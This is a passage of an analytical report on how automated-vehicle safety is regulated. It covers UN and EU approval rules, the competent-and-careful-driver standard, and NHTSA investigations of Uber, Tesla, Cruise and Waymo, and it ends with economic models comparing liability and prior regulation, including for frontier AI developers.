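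*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, a 2025 paper, argues that carmakers moving from driver assistance to automated driving need a safety case that explains how the evidence shows the system is safe to release, because collecting the documents that standards require is no longer enough.

Makers must test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and each method has a different weakness. A simulator can run a million emergencies, but all of them may be wrong in the same way. A track has real brakes and real weather but allows far fewer tests. On public roads all the conditions are real, but children seldom run in front of the car. Makers therefore have to show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible. If simulated cameras detect a child half a second earlier than real ones would, a car at 27 km/h gains 3.75 metres of braking distance. On the earlier estimate,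 the Waymo needed only about 3 metres to slow from 17 mph to 6, so an error of that size could make a serious collision look like a near miss in the simulation.

The regulations take account of actual harm after approval, when makers must monitor and report on how their cars perform, and the cars must store safety data that authorities can examine. Makers must report collisions as critical occurrences, but a collision doesn't prove that the car broke the rules. For that reason, a working paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs proposed removing collisions from the list of failures to meet the driving requirements. On that reading, someone still has to judge whether the car's driving met the requirements.

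### What remains of crisis testing

In March 2026 Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told WP.29 that the texts rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring "than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) reproduces the minutes that record this remark. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the draft GTR similarly, as a framework with no single "bright-line performance metric".

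Emergencies still matter under this approach. According to Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*, an automated driving system has to respond appropriately in normal (usually called nominal), critical and failure scenarios. Driving past parked vans at a suitable speed is a normal scenario, a child stepping out makes it critical, and a camera that stops working makes it a failure scenario. The maker's evidence has to cover all three, so a car that brakes late should do badly even if its maker has good safety procedures.

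Other regulations also still include fixed tests. Regulation No. 157 keeps its formula for cars that cut in, although the UN working party on automated vehicles also adopted safety management amendments to it in September 2026. The EU has kept its staged emergencies, such as the object just past a curve in its valet-parking tests.

### How the EU's rules compare

EU Regulation 2022/1426 uses the same three groups of scenarios. The European Commission's original text described nominal scenarios as reasonably foreseeable situations without critical interactions. Critical scenarios included rare and unexpected conditions, such as heavy rain or sun glare, that lead to emergency operation. "Critical" therefore covers more than crises. A car blinded by glare on an empty road is in a critical scenario even though nobody is in danger, and slowing down there is a precaution.

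The EU regulation explicitly requires anticipatory behaviour. Under Regulation No. 185, the broadest basis for requiring the same caution is the general standard of a competent and careful human driver. Such a driver slows down where children may be out of sight, so a manufacturer that ignored the risk of hidden pedestrians could hardly claim to meet that standard.

The UN rules also set a stricter comparison with human drivers. The EU's definition of unreasonable risk compares the car with a manually driven vehicle but doesn't specify how well that vehicle is driven. Regulation No. 157 has a similar definition but compares the car with "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". Nolte and colleagues treat the two definitions as the same, although the average driver falls well short of a careful one.

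Both definitions concern the overall level of risk. According to Nolte and colleagues, the probability of harm depends on how often something hazardous happens, how long the car spends in places where it could hurt someone, and how likely the car is to control the danger. Suppose a fleet passes schools a million times a year at drop-off time. On one pass in 10,000, a child steps out when the car is going too fast to stop gently, and hard braking prevents 95% of the resulting collisions. That leaves five collisions a year. The company could halve that number by making half as many trips past schools, by approaching more slowly so that half as many encounters become dangerous, or by improving the braking so that it prevents 97.5% of the collisions.

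A regulator who looked only at overall risk would let a manufacturer make up for a system's careless driving with quick reactions. The careful-driver standard gives the regulator better grounds to object, because a careful person doesn't drive fast past a school, even with good reflexes.

Like Germany's Act, the EU's rule on unavoidable harm bans weighing people by personal characteristics but leaves open whether a car may hit one person to save five. Using a careful driver as the model doesn't help much here, because careful people disagree about the answer.

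### Matching a competent and careful driver

The forum's working party submitted a guidance document for both instruments on 13 November 2026, for WP.29's meeting the following week. The document is meant to help manufacturers and authorities apply the rules in the same way. According to GlobalAutoRegs, an earlier draft added explanations and examples but no new obligations.

A working paper for that guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, describes the competent and careful driver as a general concept that applies to any technology. Makers should explain how they define and use the concept, and allow for differences between countries. They may choose a method based on a reference driver, one based on behaviour, or a combination, and authorities should not presume that any single approach is better.

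Waymo used a reference driver for its Santa Monica comparison. A behaviour-based method would presumably start from what careful drivers do, such as leaving room for cyclists and slowing down near schools, and check whether the car does the same. The two methods could lead to different verdicts on Santa Monica, where the car apparently braked well but may have approached too fast.

A maker that can choose either method may pick the one that makes its car look better. Using both would be harder to exploit, because comparison with the reference driver would test the car's braking and the list of behaviours would test how it approaches a hazard. The working paper allows makers to use both but doesn't require it.

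Data about real drivers can also mislead, and the working paper recommends care in selecting, processing and interpreting it. Suppose a maker records drivers passing a school at drop-off time and finds a median speed of 18 mph. It then removes everyone who was speeding or using a phone, and the median falls to 14 mph. Both medians describe typical drivers, but only the lower one comes close to describing careful drivers. By the earlier calculation for Santa Monica, a car travelling at 14 mph that braked when the Waymo did would stop before reaching the girl, while one travelling at 18 mph would hit her at about 8 mph.

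### Does the standard mean anything definite?

Before the new rules existed, critics complained that the existing ones were vague. Nolte and colleagues found that Regulation No. 157 and the EU regulation define unreasonable risk but neither "risk" nor "safety". Engineers generally understand safety as the absence of intolerable risk, whereas lawyers and the public may take it to mean no risk at all. If a court required no risk at all, a manufacturer could meet every technical requirement and still lose the case.

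The new UN rules address part of this complaint. They allow for some remaining risk and specify the kind of driver the car has to match. But the working paper lets each manufacturer decide how to measure that driver, so two companies could both comply while meaning quite different things by "careful".

Supporters see this openness as a strength. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, who leads research on safe autonomy at Warwick, welcomed the "technology neutral" approach and expected common rules to spare developers extra work. Technology neutrality is reasonable because a rule written around today's sensors and maps might soon be out of date. But it also gives more power to whoever interprets the standard, and countries have only begun to compare their interpretations, through UN working party workshops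 that first met in October 2026.

### Evidence from the company under review

The maker writes the safety case, chooses the comparison with human drivers and runs most of the tests. An outsider could hardly do all of this, because the maker knows the system best, but the maker also wants the approval. The rules rely on several checks, including audits, a requirement for credible test methods, an authority that can refuse approval, and monitoring of the cars in use. If a safety case predicts one hard stop near a school per 10,000 trips and monitoring finds ten, the authority has reason to doubt the rest of the safety case.

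These checks need skilled, independent people and an up-to-date safety case. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, a 2026 paper on cars that take instructions in ordinary language, describes safety cases as expensive to produce and hard to maintain. Each software update can undermine a claim that was previously true. If the safety case takes longer to update than the car, the approved version will soon be out of date.

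Mutual recognition makes the quality of the first review more important. During the drafting, Switzerland asked whether the paragraph on the powers of approval authorities also applied to authorities receiving another country's approval. The British delegate replied that it covered only the authority granting the approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). It matters little which country runs a fixed braking test. A lenient authority could do much more damage when reviewing a safety case, because two honest reviewers can disagree about whether an argument is good enough, and a manufacturer could apply to the more lenient one.

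The rules are also incomplete for cars that depend on people, such as the remote worker who directed the Waymo to the kerb in Santa Monica. A British paper from October 2026 suggests that the drafters may need new requirements for how a car should behave when it needs remote help and doesn't get it. This gap is serious for robotaxis because a whole fleet could lose contact with its remote staff at once.

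### Pedestrians, cyclists and animals

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) criticised the draft of the EU's 2022 regulation because the tests in it focused mainly on other vehicles. ETSC thought this was inadequate for cars that would drive in towns, where pedestrians and cyclists behave in many different ways.

The criticism is weaker today because of the EU's duty of anticipation and its new valet-parking tests, which use an object to represent a vulnerable road user. An annex to Regulation No. 185 also lists pedestrian and cyclist behaviours, and covers animal behaviours in as much detail. But the list doesn't set tests with required results, so it is still largely up to the maker to show that a car can cope with, say, a child on a scooter who changes direction halfway across the road.

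The definition of a road user caused a late dispute. In May 2026 a delegate from Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as "other road users". Some experts wondered whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question to a later meeting.

### Cars whose reasoning nobody can inspect

A safety case is easiest to write when a car has separate parts for perception, prediction and planning, because the manufacturer can make a claim about each. Some newer cars use an end-to-end system, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decision. A Japanese paper from October 2026 lists the advantages of such systems, including flexible responses to traffic and less need for detailed maps. It also lists concerns that nobody can see how the model reached a decision, that engineers may be unable to reproduce what it did, and that investigators may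 not find the cause of a crash.

These problems affect evidence about precautions more than evidence about braking. A tester can put a dummy in front of an end-to-end car and measure when it stops, without knowing anything about the model. To predict whether the car will slow down outside an unfamiliar school, it would help to know what the car treats as a warning. A car that learned to slow down for the yellow signs near schools in its training data may not slow down where the signs are white. The maker can test many more schools, but it can't simply look up the rule the car is following.

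GlobalAutoRegs reports that governments and companies Japan consulted broadly agreed that the framework of Regulation No. 185 also suits end-to-end systems. That is plausible for the general duties, because a maker can use a system's results as evidence even if it can't explain each decision. It is harder to say whether this evidence is strong enough for rare hazards, which have the fewest results. Japan has proposed identifying the problems first and then considering amendments, possibly including requirements specific to end-to-end cars. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the final drafts of the next round of changes are due by January 2029. By then, cars approved under the first version could have been on the road for almost two years.

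## Does enforcement after a failure secure precautions? US vehicle investigations

Under the UN rules, a manufacturer must show an authority its precautions before the car goes on sale. In the United States, NHTSA usually asks about them only after something has gone wrong. Its investigators have often traced a failure to a missing precaution, but they have had less success in making sure the company fixes the problem.

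### From a crash report to a recall

An investigation can go through five stages, though many skip one or end early.

1. NHTSA learns of a problem. Since 2021 its Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems and some driver-assistance systems. After the Santa Monica crash, Waymo told the agency the same day and filed the required report five days later, as NHTSA recorded.
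2. The agency's Office of Defects Investigation opens a preliminary evaluation. It looks for similar incidents and sends the company questions.
3. If the problem looks serious, the office moves to an engineering analysis, which can include its own tests.
4. The maker recalls the vehicles, usually without waiting for an order. If it refuses, NHTSA can order a recall but may have to defend the order in court.
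5. If NHTSA doubts that the remedy worked, it opens a recall query, which can lead to another recall.

NHTSA can order a recall for a defect only if the defect poses an unreasonable risk to safety. In a 1975 case about General Motors wheels, a federal appeals court held that the government can prove a defect by showing a significant number of failures in ordinary use, including foreseeable misuse. No one needs to have been hurt. But the defect must be in the vehicle, so a company with chaotic testing and no safety staff doesn't break this law until its cars show a fault. Even then, the recall corrects the fault without requiring the company to change its management.

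Companies have to answer NHTSA's questions. In 2025 the penalty for refusing was up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a cap of about $139 million for a related series of violations. A single violation would take more than 13 years to reach the cap, although NHTSA could presumably count each unanswered question as a separate violation.

The Standing General Order covers crashes, so it misses dangerous driving that doesn't cause one. In 2024 NHTSA investigated Waymo's cars for hitting gates, chains and parked vehicles and for driving in opposing lanes. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024) lists 31 incidents, including 20 from the mandatory reports and 11 that the agency found through posts and videos on sites such as Reddit and YouTube. Waymo later recalled 1,212 vehicles over collisions with gates and chains. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025),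 the recall covered software older than a November 2024 release, but Waymo didn't file it until May 2025.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with one employee on board to supervise. In its final report, from November 2019, the NTSB reconstructed the seconds before the crash.

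| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car's radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The software switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.2 | The software recognises an imminent collision but holds back from braking |
| 0.2 | The car begins to slow and sounds an alarm |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the wheel |

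Each time the software changed its classification, it discarded the record of her movement, so it failed to predict that she would keep crossing. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

The delay before braking mattered a great deal. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 43 mph and was about 23 metres away, roughly the distance it would need to stop if it braked at 8 metres per second squared. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so the car might still have hit her, but at a speed far below the actual 39 mph.

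The car plainly failed the crisis test. The NTSB also examined Uber's earlier decisions. Uber had deliberately added the one-second pause so that false alarms would not cause violent braking, and it relied on the operator to handle emergencies. She was watching a television show on her phone and spent about a third of the trip looking away from the road. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one, seldom checked what its operators were doing, and switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. The board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, and attributed them to an inadequate safety culture. It also criticised Arizona's oversight.

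Uber stopped testing after the crash and resumed nine months later with two operators in each car, Volvo's braking switched on and no one-second pause. The NTSB had no power to order these precautions or to impose them on other companies. It recommended that NHTSA require every company testing automated cars on public roads to submit a safety assessment, and that NHTSA evaluate those assessments.

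### Tesla's Autopilot and the inattentive driver

Tesla's Autopilot is a driver-assistance system rather than an automated driving system (ADS), because the driver has to supervise it while it steers, accelerates and brakes. If a Tesla on Autopilot runs into a parked fire engine, a regulator who looks only at the last few seconds before the crash could blame the driver for not braking. In January 2017 NHTSA closed an early inquiry into a fatal Autopilot crash without finding a defect.

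NHTSA opened another investigation in August 2021, after a series of collisions between Teslas and parked emergency vehicles, and moved to an engineering analysis the following June. It studied 467 crashes in detail. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid. NHTSA also found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. It concluded that Tesla's methods for keeping drivers attentive were too weak for a system that allowed them to do so little.

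NHTSA was judging Tesla's precautions. It expected the company to design for the fact that drivers who have little to do will stop paying attention. Because of the 1975 ruling on foreseeable misuse, the agency didn't have to show that Autopilot had malfunctioned.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars but said it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis. A software update made the warnings more prominent, added checks on attention and suspended Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings. In April 2024 NHTSA closed the analysis and immediately opened a recall query, because cars with the update had also crashed. It was also concerned that Tesla had made part of the remedy optional and let drivers reverse it. The query was still open a year later.

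### Cruise and the missing facts

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked hard but hit her. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

The first impact would have been difficult for anyone to avoid. Pulling over was also a crisis decision, but it followed from Cruise's engineers' earlier choice to treat leaving the traffic lane as the safe response to most collisions. In November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that a car in this situation would stay where it was.

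Most of the penalties concerned what Cruise told regulators. Its first crash reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October and said that Cruise hadn't shown it video of the pull-over. A law firm hired by Cruise later reported that employees had tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection, but the firm also blamed weak leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators. Cruise paid $112,500 to the state's utilities commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report.

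The fines, about $2.1 million together, were trivial for a company on which General Motors had spent billions. Losing the permits hurt much more, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. An agency that relies on companies' reports needs them to be honest, so it makes sense to punish concealment. But none of the fines was for the original decision to let a car pull over without knowing whether someone was underneath it. NHTSA used its settlement to require a plan for better reporting and regular meetings with the company, neither of which an ordinary recall would have required.

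### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's cars began passing stopped school buses in the autumn of 2025. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). No crash had occurred, so the agency would not have learned of the incidents through the Standing General Order.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributed the problem to a conflict between two sensible aims, stopping for school buses and not blocking buses or other priority vehicles. A software release on 20 August changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting behind a school bus sometimes classified itself as blocking the bus and drove on while the stop arm was still out. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. The company decided on an urgent fix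 on 30 October, had installed it on all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November, and filed the recall on 10 December.

Waymo reported 12 related citations and no collisions, and said its cars could still use their sensors to detect and avoid pedestrians while passing a bus. That amounts to a defence based on the crisis test, since it relies on the car reacting well if a child steps out. But the law requires drivers to stop so that children's safety doesn't depend on anyone's reactions. Waymo's Safety Board also considered how often human drivers pass school buses, and still decided on a recall.

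NHTSA's questions went well beyond the car's behaviour. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, the agency asked for:

- the rules by which a car or a remote worker decides whether to proceed past a stopped bus
- any differences between cities, and the reasons for them
- relevant tests and simulations, and design changes going back to March 2020
- the procedures for grounding the fleet or restricting where it drives
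- how Waymo designs the screen its remote workers use.

The questions about remote workers turned out to be the right ones. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that on 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo in Austin correctly stopped for a bus that was picking up children. The car then sent its remote staff a question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past with the bus's stop arms still extended. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

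The November fix could hardly have prevented this, because the car had stopped and a person overrode it. A better precaution might have been to require a second opinion before a car passes anything that looks like a school bus. NHTSA had asked about the remote workers' role 40 days earlier, but its question didn't oblige the company to change anything.

The school district wanted Waymo to take the simpler precaution of keeping its cars off the road at pickup and drop-off times. Austin ISD told Waymo it had counted 19 illegal passings of school buses since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo's letter of 5 November reassuring the district about its software. In one case a student was still in the road. Waymo was installing the fix until 17 November, so the cars in some of those five cases may not have had it yet. Topka (2025) of NHTSA asked Waymo in a 24 November email, *School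 Bus Follow Up Austin*, whether it had stopped driving at those times or planned to. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo replied publicly that its fixes were sufficient and it would not suspend service. By mid-January the district's count had reached 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

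On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its evaluation and opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 cars. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo answered that it had made "significant improvements to vehicle behavior around school buses" and had received no citations since March, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

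Both statements could be true. The faulty software was in wide use for only about nine weeks, while perhaps 35 school weeks have passed since the fix. If there had been 20 incidents before the fix and 25 after it, most would have come afterwards even though the weekly rate had fallen by about two-thirds. NHTSA has kept the real totals confidential, so outsiders can't do this calculation. Waymo's figure is also hard to interpret, because schools were closed for much of the summer and a car gets a citation only if someone records the violation and pursues it. Still, the fix didn't stop the problem, and NHTSA took nearly a year to begin a formal review of whether it had worked.

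### Flooded roads and closed lanes

In 2026 Waymo also used recalls to limit where its cars could drive, which is an organisational precaution. On 20 April an empty car detected floodwater on a 40-mph road, slowed, and drove into it. The same day, Waymo barred its cars from places and weather where they were likely to meet flooding on faster roads. It recorded this restriction as the interim remedy in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) while it worked on a permanent one. Recall law developed around faulty parts, but this remedy changed the conditions in which the cars could drive (their operational design domain).

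The freeway restrictions were less successful. In Waymo's account, given in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes, in some cases because the software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again. In Fox Business's *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*, a spokesperson said the company was working to "integrate recent technical learnings into our software". Waymo started updating the cars on 16 June and began returning them to freeways on 25 June.

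Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo's cars had eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and that three cars entered a construction zone on 9 November. The next day, another car briefly used the shoulder to try to get past police who were holding back traffic. California's DMV then barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo soon stopped freeway trips nationwide. It later filed two recalls, which apparently covered its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. The recall for closed lanes still had no permanent fix at the end of November. The other was for cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, and Waymo had already updated the software.

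The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that Waymo called the recalls standard steps in its approach to safety and said the closed-lane incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. The DMV could act before a car hit any of the construction workers on foot, who are the people most at risk in a closed lane. A regulator who judged only the harm record would have had no reason to act, given Waymo's good results on city streets.

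California could act so quickly because it controls the permits. It has been stricter than NHTSA before. According to a California State Assembly paper, NHTSA accepted Pony.ai's corrected code as a sufficient remedy after one of the company's cars hit roadside barriers. California gave back the company's permit only on condition that a safety driver was in the car.

### How long it took, and what changed

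| Case | Start | Response | Time | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Crash, March 2018 | NTSB's final report, November 2019 | 20 months | Recommendations without legal force |
| Tesla | Investigation opened, August 2021 | Recall, December 2023 | 28 months | More crashes, then a recall query |
| Cruise | Crash, 2 October 2023 | State suspended permits, 24 October | 22 days | Recall, fines, end of the business |
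| Waymo, school buses | First known case, 22 September 2025 | Fix on all cars, 17 November | 8 weeks | More passings, then a recall query |
| Waymo, construction zones | First reported case, 11 April 2026 | Fix on all cars, 29 June | 11 weeks | More cars in closed lanes, then a state ban |

The companies and the state of California could change where the cars drove, and they responded fastest. Waymo owns its robotaxis and can update them remotely, so its fixes took weeks. Federal investigations took much longer, though NHTSA's attention may have sped up Waymo's work. Waymo decided on its urgent school-bus fix 13 days after the investigation opened, but its engineers were already studying the problem that month, and outsiders can't tell how much difference the agency made.

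Federal enforcement did more to reveal facts. Without the recall report, few people would know that a change in how the cars predicted other road users had made them pass school buses. Waymo's competitors can now check their own software for the same problem. Investigations may also have deterred careless practices at other companies, but these cases would show little evidence of that because they all began with a failure.

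The remedies were often narrower than the problems. Waymo stopped its cars from driving on to clear the way for a bus, but a remote worker later sent one past a bus for another reason. It improved how its cars handled planned closures in Phoenix, and a month later its cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones. Each fix may have worked on the fault it was meant for, but a regulator that requires a remedy for each known fault will always be behind if the company isn't good at finding the next one itself. A safety management system is meant to look for unknown faults, and NHTSA has no rule requiring one.

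### Guidance before the next failure

The guidance that NHTSA began drafting in July 2026 could help fill this gap if it covers safety management systems and safety cases. The agency's questions to Waymo about school buses already resemble an outline of a safety case, covering the rules for proceeding, the tests behind them, the role of remote workers and the conditions for grounding the fleet. A company that had written good answers to these questions before launch might have noticed how much depended on a correct response from one person in Michigan.

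Because the guidance would be voluntary, the companies that most need it could ignore it. It might still help NHTSA in later investigations as a published account of good practice to compare a company's conduct with, although departing from it wouldn't in itself be a defect. The comment period runs until the middle of 2027, more than seven years after the NTSB asked NHTSA to make safety assessments compulsory.

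## Does liability for harm make companies take enough care?

Economists who study accidents have proposed making companies pay for all the harm they cause, so that they look for faults themselves without waiting for a recall. A company would then have a financial reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. The regulator wouldn't have to inspect the precautions or even know what they were.

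### When paying for harm is enough

Suppose a company's product has a 2% chance of causing $500 million of harm, and a $3 million precaution would cut the chance to 1%. Expected harm would fall from $10 million to $5 million, so the precaution is worth its cost. A company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes will take the precaution even if no rule requires it.

Now suppose the company has only $200 million. It can't lose more than that, however much harm it does, so the precaution cuts its expected loss from $4 million to $2 million. The precaution costs $3 million and saves the company only $2 million, so the company skips it. The company would need more than $300 million in assets before the precaution paid for itself.

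The chance of escaping a lawsuit has the same effect. A rich company that expects victims to sue only half the time saves $2.5 million, and also skips the precaution. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, put both problems into one formula. A company chooses the spending on care, x, that minimises

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y),

where p(x) is the chance of an accident, q the chance of a suit, h the harm and y the company's assets. Society wants to minimise x + p(x) × h. The two match only if a suit is certain and the company can pay for the whole harm.

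A prior rule solves this problem, because every company must take the precaution before it may operate, whatever its assets. But a rule can also burden companies that pose less risk. If a company could cause only $100 million of harm, the precaution saves just $1 million, which is $2 million less than it costs. In Shavell's model, the regulator can't tell companies apart, so it sets one standard to suit the average risk. That standard is too strict for the safest companies and too lax for the most dangerous.

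Compulsory insurance is another solution. An insurer that covered the full $500 million and set its price equal to its expected claims would charge $10 million without the precaution and $5 million with it, so even the company with $200 million would spend the $3 million. The company wouldn't buy this policy voluntarily, because its expected cost without insurance is only $4 million. To offer the lower price, the insurer has to check that the company took the precaution, so the insurer, instead of the state, inspects precautions.

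### Shavell's four conditions

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, which a law journal published in 1984, names four things that decide between liability and prior regulation:

1. Who knows more about the risk. If the company does, liability lets it use that knowledge to choose its own precautions.
2. Whether the company could pay for the harm.
3. Whether it might escape a suit, for instance because nobody can trace the harm to its source.
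4. What each system costs to run. Courts have to act only after an accident, while inspectors have to look at careful companies too.

Shavell thought that actual practice broadly followed these conditions, with liability governing ordinary accidents and regulation governing serious hazards to health and the environment.

In 1977, Donald Wittman compared prior regulation, which monitors inputs such as a car's speed, with liability, which monitors outcomes such as collisions. Outcomes cost less to monitor when accidents are rare and easy to see, but a single outcome is weak evidence of how much care was taken. In the example, a company that skips the precaution still has a 98% chance of a clean record, against 99% for one that takes it. Liability can work anyway, because the company knows what it skipped and fears having to pay for any harm. If it can't pay, the regulator can't rely on that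 threat or judge the company's care from its record.

### Negligence examines precautions too

So far we have assumed that the company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Lawyers call this strict liability, and it resembles the harm-record test. Under negligence, the more usual rule for accidents in the United States, a company pays only if it took less than reasonable care. Courts applying negligence therefore judge precautions, but only after someone has been hurt.

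The difference changes what the company with $200 million does. Suppose courts regard the $3 million precaution as reasonable care. If the company takes the precaution, it owes nothing after an accident. If it doesn't, it has a 2% chance of losing everything, an expected loss of $4 million. It therefore takes the precaution, as would any company with more than $150 million. Under strict liability, a company would need more than $300 million before it did the same.

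That advantage depends on knowing what a court will demand. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990) showed in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* that uncertainty about the legal standard makes negligence liability inefficient, and that prior regulation can help. Suppose a company that can pay damages in full thinks a court would find it negligent 40% of the time if it skipped a precaution and 30% of the time if it took it. Skipping the precaution costs $4 million in expected damages. Taking it costs $3 million plus $1.5 million in expected damages, so the company skips it.

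A little uncertainty can have the opposite effect. Suppose the company has taken the precaution but thinks there is a 40% chance that a court would also expect a second one, which costs $1 million and prevents only $500,000 of expected harm. Buying the second precaution cuts the damages the company expects to pay by $2 million, so the company buys it, although society would be better off if it didn't.

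A minimum standard helps in the first case, but in the second it could make an overcautious company even more cautious. Where regulation does help, Kolstad and colleagues would set the minimum below the ideal level of care, because the threat of liability pushes companies above the minimum. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) found that this argument needed one more mild assumption. Shavell also recommends a lower standard when regulation and liability are used together, unless companies are so poor or so unlikely to be sued that liability adds nothing. The 1987 version of Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen's paper gave car accidents as a case where the legal standard is well known and genetic engineering as one where it is very uncertain. Robotaxis fall between the two, and frontier AI is surely closer to genetic engineering.

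Industry standards can clarify how much care the law requires. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force in the United States, because courts ask what reasonable practice would have been. A developer that skips a test all its rivals run would then have trouble defending itself in court.

### A robotaxi fleet

Liability is well suited to most of Waymo's crashes. The company knows far more about its software than NHTSA does. At $1 million each, the 183 injury crashes in its record through June 2026 would have cost $183 million, which its parent, Alphabet, could easily afford. Victims generally know whose car hit them, and the car's sensors will have recorded much of what happened.

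Administrative costs are a weaker reason to prefer liability over regulation for robotaxis than for human drivers. A regulator can cover thousands of robotaxis by reviewing one software release, while no regulator could inspect the habits of millions of motorists.

Liability gives companies less reason to take care when a car's bad driving leads to no claim. When Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses, nobody could sue for an injury because no child was hit. In theory, the company should still have considered what it would owe if a car later hit a child. But if a collision is very unlikely on any one pass, the expected payment is small, and engineers may not know about the fault.

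Deaths are another difficulty, because money can't compensate the person who died. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* finds that negligence liability alone is inefficient when compensation is only partial and potential victims can change their exposure to the risk, as pedestrians can by avoiding a street. In that case, combining liability with regulation may be best.

Liability gives a company too little reason to prevent a failure of its whole fleet if the harm would exceed what the company could pay. At $9.4 million per death, the imagined cyberattack that killed 10,000 people would do $94 billion of harm. A robotaxi company with $10 billion would have a financial reason to count only about a ninth of it.

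### A frontier developer

The worst harms from frontier models could be far larger than that. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts them with the risks of misusing narrower systems such as self-driving cars, and argues that negligence suits frontier developers better than strict liability does. In one of his examples, a developer with $5 billion could cause a $200 billion catastrophe and can choose among three safety regimes. The table shows the cost of each regime in millions of dollars, including expected harm or damages.

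| Safety regime | Price | Chance of catastrophe | Cost to society | Cost to developer under strict liability | Under negligence, if courts require "advanced" | Under negligence, if courts require "comprehensive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,010 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 | 50 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 400 | 205 | 200 | 200 |

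Society does best with the comprehensive regime, but under strict liability the developer picks the basic one. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence liability gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt either of the stronger regimes, but by his figures this is true only of the advanced one. A developer acting on these costs alone would not spend $200 million to avoid an expected loss of at most $100 million, so if courts treated anything less than the comprehensive regime as negligent, it would go back to the basic one. Negligence liability helps, but a rule requiring the comprehensive regime in advance would help much more.

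Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, is the best-known advocate of strict liability for frontier AI. He thinks developers should pay for the harm their systems do even if they were careful, as people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers already must. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he objects that courts ask narrow questions when they judge negligence. After a car crash, they ask whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. (In the Santa Monica case, a court would probably ask about the Waymo's speed, but not whether an empty car needed to be there.) An AI developer that ran all the standard tests would likely escape liability, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak. Under strict liability it would have to pay, which would give it a reason to invent better safeguards than the standard ones.

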